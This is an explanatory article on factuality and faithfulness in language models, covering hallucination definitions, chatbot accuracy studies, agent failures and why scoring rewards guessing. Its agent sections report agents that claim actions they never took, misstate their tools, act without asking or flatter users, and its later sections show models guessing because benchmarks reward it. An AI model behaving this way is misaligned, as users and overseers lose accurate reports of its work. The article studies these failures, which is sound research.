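# Factuality and Faithfulness in Language Models: Chatbots, Personal Agents and Long-Term Planning Agents

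## What do factuality and faithfulness mean?

Factuality and faithfulness are two standards for judging the claims a language model makes. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that a reader can check on its own. It is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if a particular source supports it, such as a document the user supplied, a search result, a stored note or the log of what a program has just done. A claim that meets one standard usually meets the other, because most sources are mostly right. But the exceptions are common enough that a model can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and researchers who report how often models "hallucinate" are frequently counting different kinds of error.

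### Models, context and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. In post-training, developers adapt it for use with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys both. What the model has learned is stored in its numerical weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. Newer or more private information has to be supplied in the context, the text that the model can read at a given moment, which can include instructions, the user's question, pasted documents and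 earlier turns of the conversation.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The model forms a plan and turns it into an action, typically a call to a tool such as a search engine or a calendar. The environment changes, and the model receives an observation. The system saves the action and the observation to a memory outside the model, updates its beliefs about the situation, and starts again. Lin and colleagues treat the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for decisions in which the agent has only partial information about the true state of its environment. In their example, a command to turn off the lights fails one time in ten because of a network delay or a system error. An agent that records "lights off" without checking will sometimes carry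 a false belief into every later step.

### True, supported, both or neither

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use a news report which states, correctly, that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that moves the approval to 2021 is their example of an error. Suppose that a second newspaper had misprinted the year as 2018. All four combinations then appear:

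| Year in the article | Year in the summary | Faithful to the article? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | 2021 | No | No |
| 2018 (misprint) | 2018 | Yes | No |
| 2018 (misprint) | 2019 | No | Yes |

Which of the last two summaries is better depends on the job. Someone cataloguing press coverage needs 2018, and someone writing a history of the vaccine needs 2019. A careful writer would serve both by stating that the article gives 2018 and that the approval came in 2019. That sentence makes two claims, and each answers to its own standard. (Researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" when it reveals how the model reached its answer, which is a separate matter.)

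### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a positive meaning and described methods that sharpen an image by filling in plausible detail. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for outputs "completely untethered from the source material". The standard for translation was purely faithfulness, since a translation is judged by whether it renders the original, not by whether what it says is true.

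Summarisation complicates matters because a summary can add correct information that the source lacks. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by neural systems of the day and one by the journalist. Three annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support and classified it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, given an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, one system called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, as when another system called Goldsmith "Nigel".

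Between 73 and 79 per cent of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated, as did 77 per cent of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had presumably not invented anything, since their summaries were the introductions to the articles and included background that the body did not repeat. For the systems, however, Maynez and colleagues put the share of extrinsic hallucinations that were wrong at over 90 per cent. The best system's summaries were faithful in 26.9 per cent of cases and unfaithful but true in another 7.8 per cent. Those rates describe small systems from 2020 and do not apply to current models. The categories remained in use, and Ji and colleagues tightened them so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues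 thought true additions were acceptable in a summary but noted that the field had reached no consensus.

This scheme was hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who types only a question supplies no source to be faithful to. Writers began to use "hallucination" for false statements in general, and a survey by Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user provided.

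Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reject that widening. They argue that factuality must be judged against an authority outside the model, whereas hallucination is a mismatch with what the model had access to, either its context or its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the same argument to Augenstein and colleagues (2024). On this view, an "extrinsic" hallucination is one that is inconsistent with the training data. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is wrong, because the Paris games have since taken place, but it is not a hallucination. If a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked where the document puts them, it has hallucinated, even though the games did take place in Paris.

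The distinction helps developers because the Tokyo answer needs newer information, while the Mars answer needs closer reading. It is hard for outsiders to apply, since few people can inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Under their rule, a falsehood also doesn't count as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, even though it can still mislead a person who acts on the answer. The broader usage is more practical. It defines a hallucination as a claim stated as fact that is either false about the world or unsupported by the source that should settle it. Because this definition covers both kinds of error, a hallucination rate is meaningful only if it comes with a statement of which kind it counts.

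Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much hangs on the choice. They collected 900 answers by three small models to questions from public datasets, each of which comes with a short reference answer. For a reference R and a claim c, they separate two rules:

- Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if R fails to support any claim c in it.
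- Under the factual rule, it is hallucinated only if R contradicts some c, or if some c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

A human annotator, applying the factual rule, accepted 147 of the 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B. The researchers then had language models label the same answers, once with a faithfulness-style instruction and once with a factual one. Of the 147 accepted answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 as hallucinated under the faithfulness instruction and 40 under the factual one. True elaborations explain much of the gap, since in a separate test, removing the added material from answers lowered the rate of false alarms from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7, also a frontier model when the researchers ran the test, flagged 28 under the faithfulness instruction and 24 under the factual one. The same answers can therefore be labelled almost entirely hallucinated or mostly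 sound, and a reader can't infer which rule a judging model applied from how strong the model is.

### One definition for all cases

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to make such hidden choices explicit. In their first example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on open questions might call it correct. They disagree about whether the answer has to match the passage or the real world.

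The definition therefore asks an evaluator to fix four things before passing judgement:

- A reference world W = (S, H, R), made up of possible states S, possible histories of interaction H (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules R for which combinations of the two are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database, a simulator or a running program.
- A view V(W, x), the part of that world which bears on the input x and which the model can observe.
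- A conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- A truth function T, which assigns to each claim c the value true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

An output contains a hallucination if at least one claim that the user can observe in it is false. In the Holmes example, if the policy gives the passage priority over the real world, "He has no real address" is false, so the reply contains a hallucination. "He is fictional" is unknown because the passage doesn't cover it. If the policy gives the real world priority instead, both claims are true, and the answer "221B Baker Street" becomes doubtful if it purports to describe a real resident of London.

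In summarization, the source document is the whole reference world. The model sees all of it, and no outside information may override it. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article in which a company, TechCorp, reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' forecasts of $2.3 billion. A summary that gives the correct revenue but says the company beat expectations contains a hallucination, because the second claim is false.

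By contrast, a model with no search tool has an empty view when it is asked an open question, such as who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The reference world still exists, and here it is the official record of prizes. The answer "Haruki Murakami" is false because the record lists Jon Fosse.

For an agent, the relevant world is its environment. Liu and colleagues describe an agent instructed to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose code contains only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit, then tries to click a button that does not exist. Under the policy here, the page takes precedence over the instruction, so the agent's implied claim that there is a Submit button is false. They distinguish this from planning errors, where the agent reads the page correctly but picks a bad action, and from failures to follow instructions, where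 it reads the page correctly but disregards the goal. Only the first is a hallucination, though all three failures may prevent the payment from being made.

The scheme works best where someone can specify the world completely. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a benchmark of gridworlds, chess and command-line tasks. In chess, the world is the position, the move history and the rules, and a chess engine checks whether a claim about a capture is true. In the command-line tasks, the world includes every file and running process, but the model receives only the printed output of commands.

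In other respects, the definition leaves much to the evaluator's judgment, as the paper acknowledges. The evaluator has to divide free text into claims, and the division affects the score. "TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion" can be counted as one false claim, or as one true claim and one false one. The output contains a hallucination either way, but the share of false claims is 100 per cent in the first count and 50 per cent in the second. Open questions have no complete reference world, so evaluators use a bounded source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, and measure agreement with that source. The choice of conflict policy can also depend on the evaluator's preferences.

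The value "unknown" creates a problem because only false claims count as hallucinations. An extrinsic hallucination in the older sense, an addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts, would seem to be unknown, and so not count. In another of the paper's examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million, and the verdict on that claim is "unknown". An evaluator can solve this by treating the source as complete, so that whatever it omits is false. That rule is sensible for an agent's log of its own actions, since "I ran the tests" is false if a complete log shows no test run, but it is much too strict for a news article. The definition therefore unifies the older ones only after someone has decided whether to treat the source as complete.

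Definitions also differ on hedged claims. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition but include "X is 70 per cent likely", because only the second is falsifiable. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a stricter definition, under which a hallucination is a confident error and a response that openly expresses uncertainty is not a hallucination, even when its best guess is wrong. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

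Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for the same line on grounds of usefulness. If every error is a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer (abstention), and it then withholds many correct answers too. They treat an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can weigh. They concede that hedges don't help if a model attaches "probably" to everything. A model that puts 60 per cent confidence on every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time has perfect calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but its hedges don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge therefore keeps an error from counting as a hallucination only if it varies with the model's actual uncertainty.

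### Honest and wrong

Confidence brings in a further question, which is whether a false statement reflects what the model "believes". Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that ordinary talk runs together. For every statement S:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

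Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness. A model that is only honest can still be wrong, because its output may match a mistaken internal state, as with the model that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Olympics. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will remove them, since the model has no uncertainty to express.

Evans and colleagues propose setting public standards for truthfulness, with honesty as a supplement. An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires first establishing what the system believes, and for many systems it is unclear whether the concept of belief applies. Honesty standards also leave a loophole, because a system rewarded for both honesty and some convenient falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They also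 give the example of a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be untrue. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way without any single part being dishonest.

Their definition of a lie does not refer to belief, for the same reason. An AI lie is a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A sales system trained to produce whatever closes a deal can lie in this sense without intending to deceive. Most hallucinations are not lies under this definition, because they were not selected to benefit the speaker.

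A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. It falls between a lie and an honest mistake. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI of its time could do and the standards of the field in question, regardless of why the system made the statement. The Tokyo answer is therefore excusable if the model had no access to recent news, but negligent if it had a report on the Paris games in its context. If an agent tells its user that all tests passed when the log in its context shows two failures, its claim is false, unfaithful and negligent. An evaluator can establish all of this without deciding whether the agent was deceiving anyone.

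## Why does the same problem matter in chatbots, personal agents and long-term planning agents?

The harm a false claim does depends largely on what happens to it next. Someone who reads it in a chatbot's answer can look it up. A personal agent, which works with one person's messages, files, accounts and stored preferences, may act on the claim and keep it for later use. A long-term planning agent, which pursues a goal over many dependent steps, often for hours or longer, may base a dozen decisions on the claim before anyone checks it.

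### One wrong refund period, three systems

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 14 days after a purchase, but a language model treats the refund period as 30 days. A customer buys a desk for £400 on 1 March. Her last day for a refund is 15 March, but the model would calculate it as 31 March.

She asks a chatbot how long she has, and it answers 30 days. The answer is false, and also unfaithful if the shop's returns page was in the context. She can notice the error at once, because her receipt and the shop's website both give the period. If she finds the mistake by 15 March, she can still return the item, but after that she depends on the shop's goodwill. Real chatbots make similar errors. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found Microsoft's Copilot wrongly telling people that a cancelled or delayed flight always entitles them to a full refund.

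Now suppose she asks a personal agent to remind her before the refund period runs out. The agent puts a reminder in her calendar for 28 March, saves "refund period: 30 days" to its memory, and tells her that the reminder is in place. Nothing she reads mentions the 30 days, so to catch the error she would have to know the policy and work back from the date. The agent could catch it by opening the order confirmation in her inbox. If neither happens, she finds out on 28 March, 13 days too late to get a refund. The note also stays in the agent's memory after this purchase. When she next buys something from the shop, the agent reads the note and repeats the error. The claim is then faithful to the agent's memory but factually false, so a check that compared the agent's answers with its memory would not detect the error.

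The planning agent has the bigger job of furnishing a home office for £1,000 by the end of April. It orders the £400 desk, later buys a better one, and plans to return the first on 25 March. By 20 March it has spent the whole £1,000. Counting on the £400 refund, it orders £400 of made-to-measure shelves. On 25 March the shop refuses the desk, leaving the user with two desks and £400 over budget. She could have prevented this before 15 March, but only if the plan had listed the refund period as an assumption and she had checked it. The agent could have read the returns page at any step, but it had less and less reason to once the budget included the refund. To repair the damage, someone has to find every later step that relied on the refund, and the maker won't take back the shelves.

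The figure is equally wrong in all three cases, but the agents act on it. A chatbot's error does harm only if a person decides to rely on it, whereas an agent may make a payment or send a message without anyone making that decision. Permission to act raises the stakes mainly where the action is hard to reverse. If an agent wrongly deletes a calendar entry, the user can usually restore it, so that mistake is less serious than a chatbot's advice that leads someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, which can't be undone.

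The customer has to catch the chatbot's mistake once, but if an agent saves the mistake in a note, it can return months later, during a task where she never asked about refunds. It is also harder for her to notice. A chatbot's user sees the claim itself, while an agent's user usually sees a work report, which is the agent's account of what it did and what resulted. A report such as "office budget on track" leaves out the refund period, so she can't question it. The report itself can also be false, for instance if the agent claims to have set the reminder but never did.

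### What chatbots get wrong in the field

One of the largest studies to grade chatbots' answers to ordinary questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal, they collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using 30 shared questions and the free versions of the products.

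The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, but not all of these problems were false statements. The closest measure of factuality is the 20 per cent of answers with major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated information. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 per cent. Some of these were failures of faithfulness, such as crediting a broadcaster with something it never reported, but others were answers that named no source. Pew Research Center noted that 81 per cent of answers had a problem of some kind, including minor ones.

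Gemini also pulled the average up. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76 per cent of Gemini's answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is about 34 per cent. The graders worked for organisations whose reporting the chatbots were using, so they were good at spotting distortions but also had an interest in the result. The products have also changed since. Some of the errors came from outdated information, such as when several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

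Tests from 2026 had more mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the sensitive topics tested, which included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Chatbots repeatedly made smaller errors, presenting old policies and figures as current and giving the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot could also answer a question correctly one day and wrongly on another, which a single round of questions would have missed. A user who checks one answer therefore learns little about whether the next will be correct.

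Models had more trouble with rumours. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and several responded with misinformation. Some did so even after the charity had published an article on the claim, so a correction that a search could find did not guarantee a correct answer.

Questions about how to vote are closest to the refund example, because the answers depend on routine details such as deadlines and forms, and a voter who gets one wrong may not get a second chance. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the default free models of six developers in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states and asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on.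 They compiled reference answers from official sources, and seven analysts graded the models' answers against them.

Of the 900 English answers, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, and 16 per cent had the core right but were incomplete or unclear. A further 6 per cent were outdated and 6 per cent were otherwise inaccurate, so 12 per cent could seriously mislead a voter. In Spanish, only 55 per cent were accurate and complete, and 18 per cent were outdated or inaccurate. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 89 per cent of the English questions accurately and completely, and the weakest, Meta's Muse Spark, answered 61 per cent.

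Models made almost exactly the refund error on a question about voting in Arizona. If officials there couldn't match the signature on a postal ballot, the old rule gave the voter five business days after the election to confirm it. The rule for 2026 allows five calendar days. Every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. For the election of Tuesday 3 November 2026, a voter who relied on it could have turned up on 10 November, two days after the real deadline.

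Whether a model gets such a detail right can depend on whether it is asked about it directly. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but officials still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the check. An agent mostly encounters rules in the middle of a larger task, so its accuracy on direct questions may overstate how reliably it handles them.

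The same models did much better with famous falsehoods. When asked leading questions about claims such as rigged voting machines or voting by non-citizens, they refuted the claim in 91 per cent of English answers and endorsed it in 1 per cent. Journalists and fact-checkers have written much more about those claims than about Arizona's signature deadline. The study leans towards hard cases because the researchers picked states with recent changes or disputes. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer products have.

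McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a later test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, which found a similar error rate. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit says it got comparable results on the web version.

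Much higher figures also circulate, usually reflecting a broader standard. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" in 90 per cent of answers about elections. Nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error. The 12 and 14 per cent figures are a better guide to how often a chatbot will give the wrong deadline, because they come from questions about how to vote.

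### Who checks an answer?

A chatbot's reader can check its answers, but she is protected only if she does. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed research on this question in *Current Opinion in Psychology*. According to a summary by Analysis Group (2026), the consultancy where O'Laughlin works, studies often fail to separate three possible responses to a false answer. A person may be sceptical, meaning that she recognises the answer as wrong or in need of checking, she may verify it against another source, and she may rely on it in a decision. The customer with the desk could doubt the 30 days, not look for the receipt, and still plan around 31 March, so a survey that measured only her doubt would wrongly classify her as safe.

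The way a chatbot writes affects the first of these. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Options for verifying the information restored some scepticism. In an Aalborg University study with 24 participants, people rated confident answers as more credible and more often made the chatbot their main source, though some lost trust in a chatbot that sounded too sure and couldn't support its claims. Neither conversational tone nor confidence is good evidence that a claim is true, so readers who rely on them will miss some errors.

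Knowing the subject is better protection, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading in the summary that the study had proved poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. It did not examine memory and contained no such figure. He caught the error because he had written the paper, and he points out that a precise number makes a sentence seem as if it has been checked.

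Links to the right source would help many users, but chatbots provide them inconsistently. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI to voters' questions. It found that accuracy was improving, but that the two products directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### What people complain about when they delegate

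Users of agents have less to check, and they complain about different things. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect, excluding plain failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem. Using a language model as a classifier, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

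Misrepresentation, in which the agent gives its user an inaccurate account, made up 17.3 per cent of these failures. In the largest group, 10.3 per cent of the total, agents reported actions they had not taken. One user found that an agent had reported an update as done but left one of 15 files unchanged. Others described agents that misstated what was in their environment or which tools they had. One agent told its user that it couldn't send email, although it had a working Gmail connection. Most of these are failures of faithfulness. Only 0.8 per cent of the complaints were about a misused citation, the sort of error that dominates discussion of chatbots.

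The 17.3 per cent figure is the share of all complaints that concern misrepresentation. It doesn't show how often agents misreport their tasks, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters had given them. The share can also change when the amount of misreporting stays the same. Agents that ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early accounted for 29.0 per cent of the failures. If developers halved that group and changed nothing else, the share for misrepresentation would rise to about 20 per cent. People also tend to post about what annoys or surprises them, and they can't post about a false report they never discovered. The researchers tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms, and in a check against human annotators it missed about a third of the failures, averaged over the categories.

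Mittal and colleagues confirmed that the shares are a poor guide to experience. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced those failures. The ranking of failures by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The failures that participants recalled unprompted were also a poor guide. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure.

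Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate failures as more serious when they thought they were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 categories). False reports of completed actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about short scenarios. Each category received 14 to 17 ratings from heavy users, 45 per cent of whom were software engineers. Engineers can also check an agent's work more easily than most people, because programming tools list every changed line. One participant routinely reviewed the actual changes to the code "rather than trusting the agent's summary". The owner of the two desks would have to work out what happened from emails and bank statements.

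### Where accuracy matters less, and what caution costs

Much of what people want from these systems hardly depends on facts. In the same survey, brainstorming was the most common use of agents, reported by 96 per cent of participants. Ten possible names for a café don't have to be true, and a short story about a shop with a 30-day refund period is no worse if the shop doesn't exist. A model that restricted itself to what it could verify would be bad at both jobs. Faithfulness can still matter in such work, since a novelist whose shop burns down in chapter two doesn't want the model to describe it as open in chapter nine. Brainstorming can also easily turn into a task that depends on facts. Someone who asks for ways to save money may act on the suggestion "return the desk by 31 March", and then the date needs to be right.

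Caution can also harm users. A voter who asks for a deadline and gets a paragraph of qualifications may give up or miss the deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues graded hedging as a fault, in the same category as incomplete answers. They also criticised models for giving definite answers where the rule was conditional or had recently changed, and asked developers to have models express uncertainty in those cases. A model can meet both demands if its hedge is specific, as in "Arizona changed this deadline, so check it with your county".

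An unsure agent can stop and ask its user, but there is little point in delegating to an agent that asks constantly. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues classified, needless requests for permission or input made up only 1.2 per cent of the failures, compared with 4.2 per cent for taking a consequential step without asking. All the doubts above apply to these shares, but the survey supports the same conclusion. Participants gave needless questions an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, one of the lowest scores for any failure, and placed the failure to ask among those that are serious and hard to notice. Most of them would probably forgive an agent for asking about the refund period before it ordered the shelves.

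## Why do language models state things that are false?

Some false claims repeat mistakes in the training text, such as popular myths. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a model trained only on true statements would produce falsehoods, and that these persist because of how models are usually graded. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

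"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The theory compares two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is sampled from a probability distribution p that contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. After pretraining, the model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates an error.

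The judging job is a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test items come from p and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns every text x a probability p̂(x). The rule is to label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let m be the share of items that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem states:

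err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The second is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the absolute difference between the total probability of T under the model and under the training distribution. A small δ is a weak form of calibration.

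The factor of 2 follows from the two ways the model can fail the test. If the model labels an error as valid, that error has a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than 1/|E| to err. It makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to m. If the model labels a valid text as an error, p puts some probability on texts below the threshold, and a calibrated model puts about the same total there. Only a little of that total can be on valid texts, since each gets at most 1/|E| and all of them together get at most |V|/|E|, so the rest is on errors.

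Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to its favoured texts, multiplying all of those probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

### Why birthdays are hard

If one person's birthday is missing from the training sample and the format of the answer is fixed, there is one valid date and there are 364 errors. With nothing to favour any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

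A more capable model would be no better at stating people's birthdays, because a birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Large models rarely get spelling or brackets wrong, because these follow patterns.

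To estimate how many birthdays are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose an archive mentions ten birthdays, of which eight are Einstein's and two belong to people who appear only once. Those two suggest that about 20 per cent of further mentions would concern somebody new. In general, let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

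err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20 per cent, N is a billion and δ is 0, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, and the model must get at least 18.9 per cent of birthday questions wrong. Hence the paper's rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. If N is only a million, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7 per cent.

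The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others the model has never seen. The model may have memorised the ones that appear once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times. The *Nature* version cites an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between errors, facts that appear once and calibration.

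Good calibration can still lead to false claims. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 of being someone's birthday has sensible probabilities. But when it has to produce text, it picks one date, and the sentence "His birthday is 3 July" doesn't show how uncertain that date is. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such confident hallucinations as a form of miscalibration because it applies the word to the confidence that a sentence conveys, rather than to the model's probabilities.

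### Why guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to abstain in such cases, but it does so only to some extent. The second half of the argument is that test scoring limits this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Over 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses gets about 10 right and makes about 3,640 false claims, but it still scores higher than a model that always abstains and makes none.

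OpenAI's post gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many false claims. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again, then repeated it after telling the models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, an increase of nearly ten false claims for each extra right answer.

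They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 per cent of the total, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer who judged the safeguard by accuracy would reject it because the share of right answers fell.

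Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained factual errors.

This shows what the tests reward, but it is harder to tell how strongly developers respond. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and was less accurate than its predecessor, so developers don't base every decision on accuracy. Subtracting points for wrong answers would weaken the incentive to guess.

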